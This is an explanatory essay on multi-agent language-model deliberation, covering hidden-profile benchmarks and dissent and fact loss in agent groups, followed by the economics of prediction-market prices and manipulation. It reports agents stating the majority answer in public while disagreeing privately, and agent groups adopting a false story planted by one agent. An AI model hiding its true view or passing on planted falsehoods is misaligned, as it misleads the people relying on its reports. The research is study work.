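*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks for language models. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. One knows that the water level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The other two leaders hold facts that together rule out the tunnel to East Town, which leaves North Hill as the only option.

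Across 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Discussion still did better than an immediate vote would have, since the models' accuracy before discussion was 8% to 22%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67% after discussion. On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested 24 groups of four people. Discussion raised the people's accuracy from 13% to 39% and GPT-4.1 agents' accuracy from 1% to 23%.

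The models' instructions probably account for part of their poor results. The instructions limited each message to one or two sentences and didn't mention that other models might know different things. The human participants didn't know this either, but they had 15 minutes to chat freely.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar test on newer models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property. The shared evidence favored the wrong option, while individual agents held facts that should have settled the choice. Each model was tested in 400 episodes. With Mythos 5, a majority of the group voted for the right option in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

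Most of the models did worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time, although 2 to 2 ties presumably counted as failures. Anthropic concludes that performance improves with model intelligence. Li and colleagues instead found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups would do. Mythos 5's result shows that a strong model can do well, but one model far ahead of the rest is weak evidence that performance improves steadily with intelligence.

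Copies of one model also tend to make similar choices, so if one agent in a hidden profile thinks its private fact is too minor to mention, its copies may well think the same about theirs. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When it asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer or a compiler that can compile itself.

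### Trusting a lone voice too little or too much

A lone agent with a surprising fact may be the only one who knows the truth, but it may also be lying. Anthropic tested the second possibility with a listening agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, without seeing the world directly. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of it, and one of them lied at a fixed rate, which nobody told the listener. Because the scouts' reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, so a careful listener could work out whom to ignore. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy on routes fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

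Groups give too little weight to a lone source in the hidden profile test, while the listener in the scout test gives too much weight to a bad source. Anthropic therefore argues that making agents generally more trusting would help with hidden profiles but make them easier to deceive, and that making them more skeptical would do the reverse.

For example, suppose 70% of surprising lone reports are true. An agent is right 70% of the time if it accepts them all, 30% if it rejects them all, and 50% if it accepts half at random. No general level of trust does better than 70%. To do better than that, the agent has to tell true reports from false ones, for example by checking them against other reports or the source's record. Courts similarly discount testimony from people with a stake in the case but still listen to a lone witness.

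The conflict applies to how much a model trusts others in general, but better judgment may avoid it. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can be good at both recognizing a decisive private fact and spotting a liar.

### Facts that disappear during discussion

A group may lose a fact even after an agent has mentioned it. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the background to 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories into short facts and marked those that could affect a yes-or-no judgment. Each agent started with some of the facts and an assigned answer, then discussed the case with the others for three rounds.

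On the news questions, when every agent read every other agent's messages, the GPT-4.1 groups had dropped 68% of the critical facts from their messages by the third round. Gemini 3 groups had dropped 35%, and Qwen 3.5 groups 28%. When GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their messages without reading anyone else's, they dropped only 19%. The facts that remained tended to be more general than those that were dropped.

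People and models normally lose some facts when they summarize, but the design made the loss permanent. In later rounds, each agent's prompt contained its own last message and the others' messages, but not its original list of facts, so a fact that no agent repeated was missing from every prompt in the next round. Keeping the original facts in every prompt might prevent much of the loss.

Wan and colleagues also ran discussions on moral cases where people largely agreed and a single model with the full background had given the right answer. The group's final answer was wrong in 19.2% of these cases. This shows that discussion can undo a correct judgment, but not how often it does more harm than good, because the test left out cases where the group might have corrected a single model's mistake. Some of the errors may have occurred because the agents had to defend particular answers at the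 start.

On the original dilemmas and news questions, the group's majority answer matched the base model's 59% to 76% of the time, depending on the model and on which agents could read one another. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a pull toward the model's prior view, which may be right. But the base model answered after reading the full background, so a match could also mean that the group reached the answer the full evidence supports.

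### Dissent that stays private

Agents may also keep quiet about disagreeing with the majority. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model when a small minority with the right answer can win over a group. Let $c$ be how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and $a$ how often it then adopts that answer privately. Let $\gamma$ be the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents toward the right answer. In each round, the minority's size is multiplied by about

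$$1-ca+(1-c)\gamma$$

The minority grows only if this is above 1, which means that $c$ must be below

$$c^*=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}$$

If $a$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.6, the threshold is about 55%. A minority that hides its view 30% of the time grows by 27% per round, while one that hides it 70% of the time shrinks by 17%.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates in real groups by comparing agents' public answers with their answers to a separate, private question. Across nine models, discussion helped less when agents withheld dissent more often relative to the threshold, and telling agents to answer honestly increased the gain. Forcing agents to always state their own answers increased the gain for only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini. The other three already gave much the same answers in public and in private.

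With those models, the missing evidence may matter more than hidden disagreement. Models that reason before answering mostly shared facts that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive facts and used them less well, but gained more from discussion. Turning off reasoning in a model that had it also increased that model's gain. Each message could contain only a recommendation and at most one private clue, so free discussion might produce different results.

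### Putting the facts first

An obvious remedy is to collect every agent's facts before any of them gives an opinion. Li and colleagues tested this and several weaker changes. The table gives GPT-4.1's results. The tests on 18 tasks started from a much lower score than the tests on three tasks.

| Change | Tasks | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell agents that their information may differ | 3 | 23% | 37% |
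| Ask agents to share all their information | 3 | 23% | 47% |
| Tell one of the four agents to dissent | 3 | 23% | 49% |
| Add an agent that summarizes each round | 18 | 4% | 24% |
| Share one or two facts and an objection to the leading option, then decide | 18 | 4% | 80% |
| Attach everything an agent knows to its first message | 18 | 4% | 93% |

Attaching the facts automatically worked much better than asking for them, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 17% to 98%. This suggests that the main problem was getting private facts into the discussion. Each agent's first message also repeated the shared facts, so the group saw those four times and each private fact only once. It still usually chose correctly, so repetition alone did not stop the group from using the private facts once they were all visible.

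A dissenter is a less reliable remedy. One dissenter helped GPT-4.1 on three tasks but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the same tasks from 89% to 31%. Changing the agents' personalities didn't preserve facts either, as Wan and colleagues found that stubborn agents kept more varied opinions but lost about as many facts. Groups that mixed GPT, Gemini and Qwen models kept 60% of the critical facts, compared with 36% for a mix of GPT versions. But groups of only Gemini kept 65% and groups of only Qwen kept 72%, so the benefit may have come from those models rather than from mixing.

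Full disclosure is easy on HiddenBench, where everything an agent knows fits in one message. An agent with thousands of pages of records must decide what is relevant, and it may not know what the others are missing. *Consilience* tries to solve this by having a controller direct the discussion. If the group agrees too early, the controller asks an agent to challenge the leading answer. If the discussion becomes repetitive, it asks the agent that has spoken least for a fact nobody has shared. Groups directed by a controller with simple fixed rules averaged 83% on HiddenBench across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents took turns. Agents that had all the facts but no discussion averaged about 70%.

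Babu and colleagues found that asking little-heard agents for facts contributed most to the improvement. This method suits HiddenBench well because every agent there holds a useful private clue, but in other settings a quiet agent may have nothing to add.

Collecting facts first also doesn't show whether they are true. Wan and colleagues gave one agent a false story based on a news article and the others true facts from the same article. GPT-4.1 recognized every one of these stories as false when it had the whole article, but 58.9% of the groups' final answers included the false information. Of the groups that adopted it early, only 12.6% had dropped it by the end.

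## Does a market price measure what traders believe or what they can spend?

Markets offer another way to bring private facts into a group's answer, because a trader who knows something the others don't can profit from it. An event contract pays \$1 if the event happens, and a matching "no" contract pays \$1 if it doesn't. Together they always pay \$1, so their prices should add up to \$1.

*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) gives the usual reason for reading the price as a probability. A trader who puts the probability at 0.7 expects the contract to pay 70 cents on average, so it makes sense to buy below that price and sell above it. If trading settles at 60 cents, the buyers put the probability above 0.6 and the sellers put it below. But the price alone doesn't show how many people are on each side, how strongly they disagree or how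 much money they have. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) criticizes earlier arguments for calling the price a "market probability" as imprecise, and works out what the price would be under explicit assumptions.

### Three traders and three answers

Suppose two small traders each hold 10% of the money and believe that an event has a probability of 0.8. A large trader holds the other 80% and believes the probability is 0.3. The table compares the plain mean of their beliefs with the price under two styles of betting, first with this split of the money and then with an equal split.

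| Way of combining the beliefs | Money split 10/10/80 | Equal money |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Price if all bet to make their wealth grow fastest | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Price if all stake everything on the better side | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The beliefs are the same in both columns, so the differences between the columns come entirely from money.

The bottom row follows Manski's assumptions. The traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected profit, and they ignore their own effect on the price. Each therefore stakes its whole budget on yes if its belief is above the price, and on no if its belief is below. Call the price $\pi$ and let $Y$ be the share of all the money staked on yes. That money buys $Y/\pi$ yes contracts, and the rest buys $(1-Y)/(1-\pi)$ no contracts. Every yes contract needs a matching no contract, so the two numbers must be equal, which gives

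$$\pi = Y$$

The price is the share of the money bet on yes. At any price between 0.30 and 0.80, only the small traders want yes, and their 20% of the money would bring the price to only 0.20. Below 0.30 everyone wants yes, which would push the price back up. The market can settle only at 0.30, where the large trader expects to break even on either side and is willing to split its budget. It puts one eighth of its budget on yes, which raises the share of all money on yes to 30%, and the rest on no.

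In Manski's terms, the price is a quantile of the money-weighted beliefs. Here, if we order the dollars by their owners' beliefs, from lowest to highest, 0.30 is the belief at the 70th percentile. The price would stay at 0.30 even if the small traders changed their belief to 0.4 or 0.99.

The middle row assumes Kelly betting, which means choosing each stake to make wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. Staking everything on a favorable bet maximizes expected profit, but a single loss then leaves the trader with nothing. A Kelly bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth instead. If $p$ is the trader's belief and $f$ the fraction of wealth staked on yes, a win multiplies wealth by $1+f(1-\pi)/\pi$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$. The best fraction is

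$$f=\frac{p-\pi}{1-\pi}$$

when $p$ is above $\pi$. A trader with a lower belief stakes $(\pi-p)/\pi$ on no. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, use these stakes to derive the market price. A trader with wealth $w_i$ and belief $p_i$ wants $w_i(p_i-\pi)/[\pi(1-\pi)]$ contracts, where a negative number means no contracts. The demands for yes and no must balance, so they sum to zero. If the wealth shares add up to one,

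$$\sum_i w_i(p_i-\pi)=0 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \pi=\sum_i w_i p_i$$

The price is the wealth-weighted mean of the traders' beliefs, which in the example is $0.1\times0.8+0.1\times0.8+0.8\times0.3=0.40$. At that price, each small trader stakes two thirds of its money and the large trader stakes a quarter, which is still more than the small traders' combined stake.

### How far the price strays from the average belief

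Manski concluded that a price is only a rough measure of traders' average belief. If beliefs are unrelated to budgets, a price of $\pi$ is compatible with any mean belief between $\pi^2$ and $2\pi-\pi^2$. At a price of 0.50, the mean could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this is the worst case. They showed that the price equals the unweighted mean belief if traders maximize the logarithm of their wealth, as Kelly bettors do, and richer and poorer traders hold the same beliefs on average. The price also equals the mean when beliefs are spread symmetrically around 0.5, whatever attitude to risk the traders share.

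Outside these conditions, they found mostly small gaps between the price and the mean belief. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the mean, though risk-neutral traders produced larger gaps. The gaps were also larger when traders disagreed more or the price was close to 0 or 1, but they were generally very small for prices between 0.20 and 0.80.

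Wolfers and Zitzewitz also looked for evidence of what people believe. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while about 62% of people polled thought Bush was more likely to win than John Kerry. They assumed that traders and the public had similar beliefs and tried many combinations of risk attitude and spread of beliefs that fit both numbers. The implied average belief that Bush would win was always between 0.54 and 0.59. In a football forecasting contest with about 1,320 players per game, the players' average probability was also close to the price on a real-money exchange, which at least shows that the two crowds agreed.

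This is a good answer to Manski's worry about risk attitudes, but not to the worry about money, because the simulations assume that wealth and belief are unrelated. The three traders break that assumption. He and Treich (2012), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Prediction Market Accuracy*, give a formula for Kelly bettors that separates the two influences:

$$\pi=\text{mean belief}+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{belief},\text{wealth})}{\text{mean wealth}}$$

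For the three traders, this is 0.63 minus 0.23. The second term is the part of the price that comes from who has the money.

Differences in risk aversion can affect the price as much as differences in wealth. In one of He and Treich's examples, two traders put an event's probability at 0.1 and 0.9, and one is three times as risk-averse as the other. The price is 0.25 if the more risk-averse trader believes 0.9, and 0.75 if that trader believes 0.1. Traders may also use the market as insurance. If everyone puts an event's probability at 0.5 but would gain a fifth of their wealth outside the market if it happened, they will bet against it to balance their risks, and He and Treich's formula gives a price of about 0.45. He and Treich call the conditions under which price equals mean belief "very stringent".

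### When wealth is a good weight

A wealth-weighted mean could be better than a plain one if the traders became rich by forecasting well. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that Kelly betting moves money in exactly this way. Substituting the Kelly stake into the trader's wealth after the bet gives

$$w_i'=\frac{w_i\,p_i}{\pi}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad w_i'=\frac{w_i(1-p_i)}{1-\pi}\ \text{ if it doesn't}$$

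Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, has the same form. If we treat $w_i$ as the prior probability that trader $i$ is the one whose forecasts are right, Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability that the trader gave to what happened, then divides by the sum of these products over all traders. That sum is the price if the event happened, or one minus the price if it didn't. The result is both the trader's new share of the money and the new probability that this trader is right.

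If the event in the example happens, each small trader's share doubles to 20% and the large trader's falls to 60%. If each trader then gives the next event the same probability as the first, its price will be 0.50 instead of 0.40. If the first event doesn't happen, the large trader's share rises to 93% and the next price will be 0.33. In both cases the price changes although no trader has changed their beliefs. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 Kelly bettors with fixed, random beliefs bet repeatedly on the same kind of event, and the price closely followed the fraction of times the event had happened so far.

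They also prove a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes. Each forecast's score is $\ln(1/p)$, where $p is the probability it gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. Over any number of questions, the market's total score is at most $\ln(1/w_i)$ worse than that of any trader $i$, where $w_i$ is the trader's starting share of the money. For a trader who started with 10% of the money, that is about 2.3 points in total, or 0.023 per question over 100 questions.

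This requires many settled questions, especially when traders are similar in skill. Suppose events of this kind happen 80% of the time. If the two small traders believe 0.8 and the large one believes 0.3, the small traders would typically have as much money as the large one after about three questions. If the large trader believed 0.7 instead, it would take about 54. Questions that share a cause also provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. A trader who correctly guesses that the polls are off by three points may win bets on seven states from that one guess.

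A trader's wealth is a poorer guide to past accuracy when some of the money comes from outside the market. If someone tops up the large trader to 80% of the money before every question, the price stays at 0.40 however often that trader is wrong. Weighting traders by wealth also requires that past accuracy carry over to the new question. A trader who made a fortune betting on basketball has just as much weight on a contract about inflation.

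Waiting for outcomes is slow, so Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, proposes letting forecasting models bet against each other as their forecasts change. In Beuoy's example, Bob and Alice start with \$50 each and forecast a basketball game. Bob starts at 80% and Alice at 50%, so the price is 0.65. When Bob lowers his forecast to 50%, his position falls to \$45. By the last quarter both say 80%, and Alice has \$59 whether or not the home team wins. She gained by reaching each new forecast before Bob did. That may be a sign of skill, but the gain depends on others later agreeing, so this method could also reward a model for anticipating a mistake the others were about to make.

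Even when traders have earned their wealth over thousands of questions, the price need not reflect all their evidence. Suppose ten Kelly bettors each have an independent clue that is right 70% of the time, all ten clues point to yes, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand. Each trader puts the probability of yes at 70%, so the price is 0.70. Pooling the clues would put the probability above 99.9%. The price can reach that level only if traders treat one another's bets as evidence and revise their beliefs.

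The derivation above leaves out that kind of learning. Beygelzimer and colleagues consider a simple version, in which each trader moves part of the way toward the market price before betting. The price is then the mean of the traders' beliefs weighted by wealth times self-confidence, where self-confidence is the share of its own belief that a trader keeps. Traders therefore have more influence when they defer less, as in a debate. If the large trader keeps half of its belief and the small ones keep all of theirs, the price rises from 0.40 to 0.47.

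### Who holds the money in real markets

A few traders supply most of the money in today's large prediction markets. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that the top 1% of accounts make up 79.2% of financial participation on Polymarket, and warns that taking a financial risk doesn't show that someone is well informed. Some traders do seem to be well informed, however. According to The Jerusalem Post, a working paper by Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung found that about 3% of Polymarket's traders account for most of the movement of prices toward the right outcome. Siemroth suggests that the rich traders might also be the informed ones, because a trader with more to invest has more to gain from research.

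*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) checks this using anonymous records of trading before the 2024 presidential election, provided by the US exchange Kalshi. The 0.2% of users who made more than 5,000 trades supplied 78.7% of the volume. They earned 1.5 cents per dollar traded, while people who traded only once lost 56 cents. Among traders with over 100 trades, the side they bet on was unrelated to the politics of their home area.

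Kalshi's prices were also more accurate than the main poll-based forecasts. On the national race, four markets without tight betting limits had Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185, compared with 0.241 to 0.252 for three poll-based models. PredictIt, which capped each trader at \$850 per contract, scored 0.219. Crane and Strumpf argue that this kind of cap keeps profit-seeking traders from setting the price. If they are right, limiting the influence of money can also remove information from the price.

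The evidence is weaker than the volume of trades suggests, because all the national scores depend on one outcome. The markets gave Donald Trump a higher chance than the models did, so his win would have given them better scores even if their extra confidence was luck. The heavy traders' profits also partly reflect his win, since 64% of their money in the main presidential contracts was on Trump. In 24 races for the House of Representatives, where Kalshi's contracts attracted less than \$250,000 in total, the polling site FiveThirtyEight beat the market by 0.192 to 0.241.

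Very low prices need care. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades on Polymarket. Buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar spent, as though a 5-cent contract were worth about 4 cents. That estimate is imprecise, and the loss became a gain of 4 cents per dollar when the researchers grouped related contracts and gave each group equal weight. Prices of 90 cents and above were much more accurate, with buyers gaining less than a cent per dollar.

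### A formula that quotes the price

A market with only a few traders may have nobody willing to take the other side of a bet. One solution is an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and moves it after each trade. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes the best-known one, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), as a shared forecast that anyone may change. Whoever changes it receives the new forecast's score and pays the previous forecast's score, so a trader makes money by improving the forecast and loses money by making it worse.

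In practice, traders buy contracts from the formula. If they have bought $q_{\text{yes}}$ yes contracts and $q_{\text{no}}$ no contracts so far, the cost function is

$$C=b\ln\left(e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b}+e^{q_{\text{no}}/b}\right)$$

and the price of yes is

$$\pi=\frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b}+e^{q_{\text{no}}/b}}$$

A trade costs the value of $C$ after it minus the value of $C$ before it. Suppose $b$ is 100 and nobody has traded, so the price is 0.50. A trader who buys 20 yes contracts pays $100\,[\ln(e^{0.2}+1)-\ln 2]$, or \$10.50, and the price rises to 0.55. If the event happens, the trader collects \$20, a profit of \$9.50. The cost depends only on where the trading starts and ends (*LOPMM*, 2026), so buying the 20 contracts one at a time would cost the same.

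The operator covers the market's losses, which can't exceed $b\ln 2$ (about \$69 here) on a yes-or-no question that starts at 0.50. That subsidy gives informed traders a reason to take part. In a randomized experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that LMSR markets were more accurate than markets in which traders dealt directly with one another.

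The parameter $b$ determines how far a given budget can move the price. When $b$ is 100, a risk-neutral trader who believes 0.8 would need \$91.63 to move the price there from 0.50. With only \$10.50 to spend, the trader stops at 0.55, and an onlooker can't tell whether the trader ran out of money or actually believes 0.55. When $b$ is 10, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.8 costs only \$9.16. But then almost anyone can move the price to their own belief, so if the three traders in the example were risk-neutral, traded once each and learned nothing from one another, the final price would be the last trader's belief.

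The order of trades can still matter when traders are cautious and return repeatedly. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) shows that the order's effect on the final price fades as the number of traders grows, but this is little help to a panel of three or four models. The panel's operator also has to choose the models' budgets and appetite for risk, as well as $b$. These choices are made before any model has looked at the evidence, and they all affect the price. $b$ also determines how much it costs to move the price deliberately.

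## Can a determined trader hold a price away from the evidence?

Some traders care more about the price than about profit. Suppose a company will cancel a product if the price in a prediction market implies a chance of success below 50%. The product's manager could buy "success" contracts to keep the price up, accepting the loss to save the project. The manager is then a manipulator, a trader who wants the price to reach a chosen level regardless of the evidence.

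The manager's chances depend on how others respond to an order when they can't tell why someone placed it. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) gives the standard model of this problem.

### An informed trader among random orders

In the one-period version, people trade an asset once and then learn its value $v$. Beforehand, everyone expects a value of $p_0$, with variance $\sigma_v^2$. The model has three kinds of participants:

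- An informed trader knows $v$ and orders $x$ units.
- Noise traders order a random total of $u$ units, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_u^2$, for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as needing cash.
- A market maker sees only the total, $y=x+u$, and sets the price at the best estimate of $v$ given that total.

Both $v$ and $u$ follow normal distributions, and they are independent. Suppose the market maker uses the rule $p=p_0+\lambda y$. The price-impact coefficient $\lambda$ is the amount by which each extra unit ordered moves the price. The informed trader's expected profit is then

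$$(v-p_0-\lambda x)\,x$$

A trader who places a larger order profits on more units but gets a worse price for all of them. The best order is $x=\beta(v-p_0)$, with $\beta=1/(2\lambda)$.

The market maker's best estimate comes from a regression of $v$ on the total order, so $\lambda$ is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the total:

$$\lambda=\frac{\beta\sigma_v^2}{\beta^2\sigma_v^2+\sigma_u^2}$$

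Substituting $\beta=1/(2\lambda)$ and solving gives

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u},\qquad \beta=\frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_v}$$

The variance that remains after people see the price is

$$\operatorname{Var}(v\mid p)=\sigma_v^2(1-\lambda\beta)=\tfrac12\sigma_v^2$$

The price therefore reveals half of the prior variance, however large the random orders are.

For example, suppose people expect an asset to be worth \$50, with a standard deviation of \$10, and the random orders have a standard deviation of 100 units. Each unit ordered then moves the price by 5 cents. An informed trader who knows that the asset is worth \$60 buys 100 units, which raises the price to \$55 on average and earns an expected \$500. If the random orders were twice as large, each unit would move the price by only 2.5 cents. The informed trader would buy 200 units and earn \$1,000, and the price would still rise to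 \$55 on average. The extra noise makes information more valuable without making the price less accurate.

### Adding a manipulator

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, added a trader who wants the price to be close to a target that the other traders don't know for certain. A simplified version of their argument treats the manipulator's order as a third part of the total, with a known mean $\bar m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$. The market maker subtracts the part that everyone expects:

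$$p=p_0+\lambda(y-\bar m),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_v}{2\sqrt{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_m^2}}$$

If everyone expects the manipulator to buy 80 units, buying 80 units has no effect on the price. Other traders discount the purchase, just as an employer discounts praise from a job candidate's mother.

The unexpected part of the manipulator's push acts as extra noise, which can make the price more accurate by making research profitable. Suppose a trader must spend \$800 on research to learn the asset's value, and everyone can see whether the trader has done so. With only the original random orders, the trader would earn \$500 from the information, so the trader doesn't do the research and the price stays at \$50 whatever the asset is worth. A manipulator whose orders have a standard deviation of about 173 units would double the standard deviation of the total noise to 200. The trader would then earn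 \$1,000 from the information and would do the research, and the price would reflect half of the variance in the asset's value instead of none. If a trader already knew the value, the manipulator would leave accuracy unchanged.

A particular attempt at manipulation can still succeed. If the manipulator buys 200 units when others expected 80, the extra 120 raise the price by \$3. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators* explains that this doesn't contradict the theory. Each unexpected order moves the price, but the possibility of manipulation makes prices more accurate on average across everything the manipulator might want.

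The post adds that this "isn't an absolute guarantee", because the theory depends on several assumptions:

- Informed traders have enough money to oppose the push and are willing to take the risk. Kyle notes that extra noise would destabilize prices if the informed trader were risk-averse. In a related model, Kyle, Ou-Yang and Wei, in *A Model of Portfolio Delegation and Strategic Trading*, find that more noise makes prices more informative when the informed trader tolerates risk well, and less informative when the trader does not.
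- Traders can learn something useful at a cost that the extra profit would cover.
- Other traders know that manipulation is possible and roughly which way it leans. If they think nobody is pushing, they will mistake the push for information.
- The manipulator can't change the outcome that the contract pays on.

### What a push costs

An automated market maker's formula moves the price in the same way whoever is buying, so it doesn't give a manipulator's orders less weight. Protection against manipulation has to come from what it costs a trader to push the price and what other traders can earn by pushing it back.

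In an LMSR market with $b=100$, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 220 yes contracts. Their cost is

$$100\,[\ln(9+1)-\ln(1+1)]=100\ln 5\approx\$161$$

If the event's true chance is 0.5, those contracts pay \$110 on average, so the manipulator's expected loss is about \$51. A trader who knows the true chance can bring the price back to 0.5 by buying 220 "no" contracts for about \$59. These also pay \$110 on average, so the trader's expected profit is \$51, the same amount the manipulator expects to lose. To restore the price of 0.9, the manipulator must spend another \$161, which adds another \$51 to the expected loss.

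These amounts are proportional to $b$, so with $b=10$ the same push has an expected cost of only about \$5. Even \$51 wouldn't deter a manager whose project is worth thousands. Correction also takes money and time. A trader who knows the truth but has only \$20 can bring the price down from 0.9 to 0.74. If the market closes right after the push, nobody can correct it.

### Manipulators in the laboratory

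*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes a 2006 test of the theory by Hanson, Oprea and Porter. Traders bought and sold an asset that could be worth one of three amounts. Half of them learned one of the two wrong amounts and the other half learned the other, so their combined information revealed its value. In some markets, certain traders also received a bonus that depended on the median price, which gave them a reason to push it up. The other traders knew about this bias and allowed for it, and the manipulation was ineffective.

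A market can also mislead people who only watch the price. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues asked observers to guess an asset's value from the trading and paid some traders a bonus when observers guessed a chosen target. According to Deck and colleagues, these traders tried to manipulate the price but did not make the observers' forecasts less accurate.

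In both experiments, manipulators bore their own trading losses, and each could hope that the others would spend the money needed to move the price. Deck and colleagues gave manipulators much stronger incentives. Eight traders received clues that were right two thirds of the time, while forecasters watched the market and bet on the outcome. In 16 of 20 rounds, there was one active manipulator, who knew the truth and had plenty of money to trade with. The manipulator earned money only from the forecasters' mistakes, so trading losses didn't matter.

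In an experiment by Deck and colleagues, manipulators made the market's prices uninformative and misled the forecasters. Offers not yet accepted remained informative, so forecasters could have learned more from them than from completed trades. Deck and colleagues deliberately designed the experiment to favor the manipulators and ran only one session of each version, so their result shows that manipulation can work but not how often it would.

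Suspicion of manipulation can do damage even without any manipulation. In *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022) had people act as managers who used market prices to choose policies. When the managers suspected manipulation, they relied too little on the prices and chose worse policies, even if nobody was manipulating the market. Someone who wants people to ignore a market might therefore only need to start a rumor that it is being manipulated.

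### Attacks on election markets

Real election markets have mostly recovered quickly from large, obvious attempts to move the price. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) studied the online market TradeSports before the 2004 US presidential election. On October 15, a single trader sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 within about three minutes. Five minutes after the attack began, its effect on the price was no longer statistically detectable. An earlier attack on September 13 lowered the price by 13 points, and its effect disappeared about 45 minutes after the selling stopped.

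The October attack may still have achieved its purpose. It involved about \$20,000 and received wide press coverage, including in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost \$200,000. Most readers probably never checked whether the price had recovered.

Rhode and Strumpf also examined election betting in New York from 1880 to 1944, when party operatives bet openly on their own candidates. After alleged attempts at manipulation, prices returned close to their earlier levels within days. Newspapers often printed the names and stakes of bettors, which probably helped others discount partisan bets. In 1900, for example, the New York Democratic leader Richard Croker made well-publicized bets on William Jennings Bryan despite privately favoring someone else. People expected politicians to back their party's candidate, so such a bet was weak evidence of who would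 win.

Historical cases can't show what prices would have done without the attempted manipulation, so Rhode and Strumpf ran an experiment. They made random investments in the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential campaign, amounting to about 2% of all trading. Prices typically returned to their initial levels within a few hours, but the experiment covered only two closely related markets.

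### Small pushes in 817 markets

Much smaller pushes lasted far longer in a larger experiment. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) took 817 markets on the platform Manifold and randomly chose whether to raise each market's price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 points or leave it alone. Traders could turn Manifold's play money into charitable donations, and at the rate for those donations, no push cost more than \$2.

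| Time after the push | Gap between raised and lowered prices |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| One week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Rasooly and Rozzi also found a lasting gap between raised and lowered prices in a follow-up in 110 markets, where traders could exchange the currency for dollars. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of about \$16. The gap shrank over the following days, possibly faster than in the main experiment, but the raised prices stayed higher on every day measured.

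Traders may have mistaken the pushes for information, since a 5-point move looks less suspicious than a sudden fall from 54 to 10. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders who adopted the market price as their own belief never reversed a push. In the real markets, prices recovered 47% of the push within a week when Metaculus had the same question, compared with 23% when it didn't. This fits the explanation, since an outside forecast gives traders another way to judge the price, but the difference was only marginally significant. Markets with more traders also recovered faster.

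The results challenge the view that manipulation is always short-lived, but they don't refute Hanson and Oprea, whose theory allows unexpected pushes to move prices. It predicts only that the possibility of such pushes will attract better-informed trading. The experiment didn't test that prediction, and a push worth \$2 offers traders little reward for research.

The lasting errors were also small. After 60 days, the pushed prices were off by about 2.8 points on average. If a price was correct before the push, an error of that size adds less than 0.001 to its expected Brier score. But it could still change a decision that depends on a threshold, such as canceling a product if its chance of success falls below 50%.

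### A trader with much of the money

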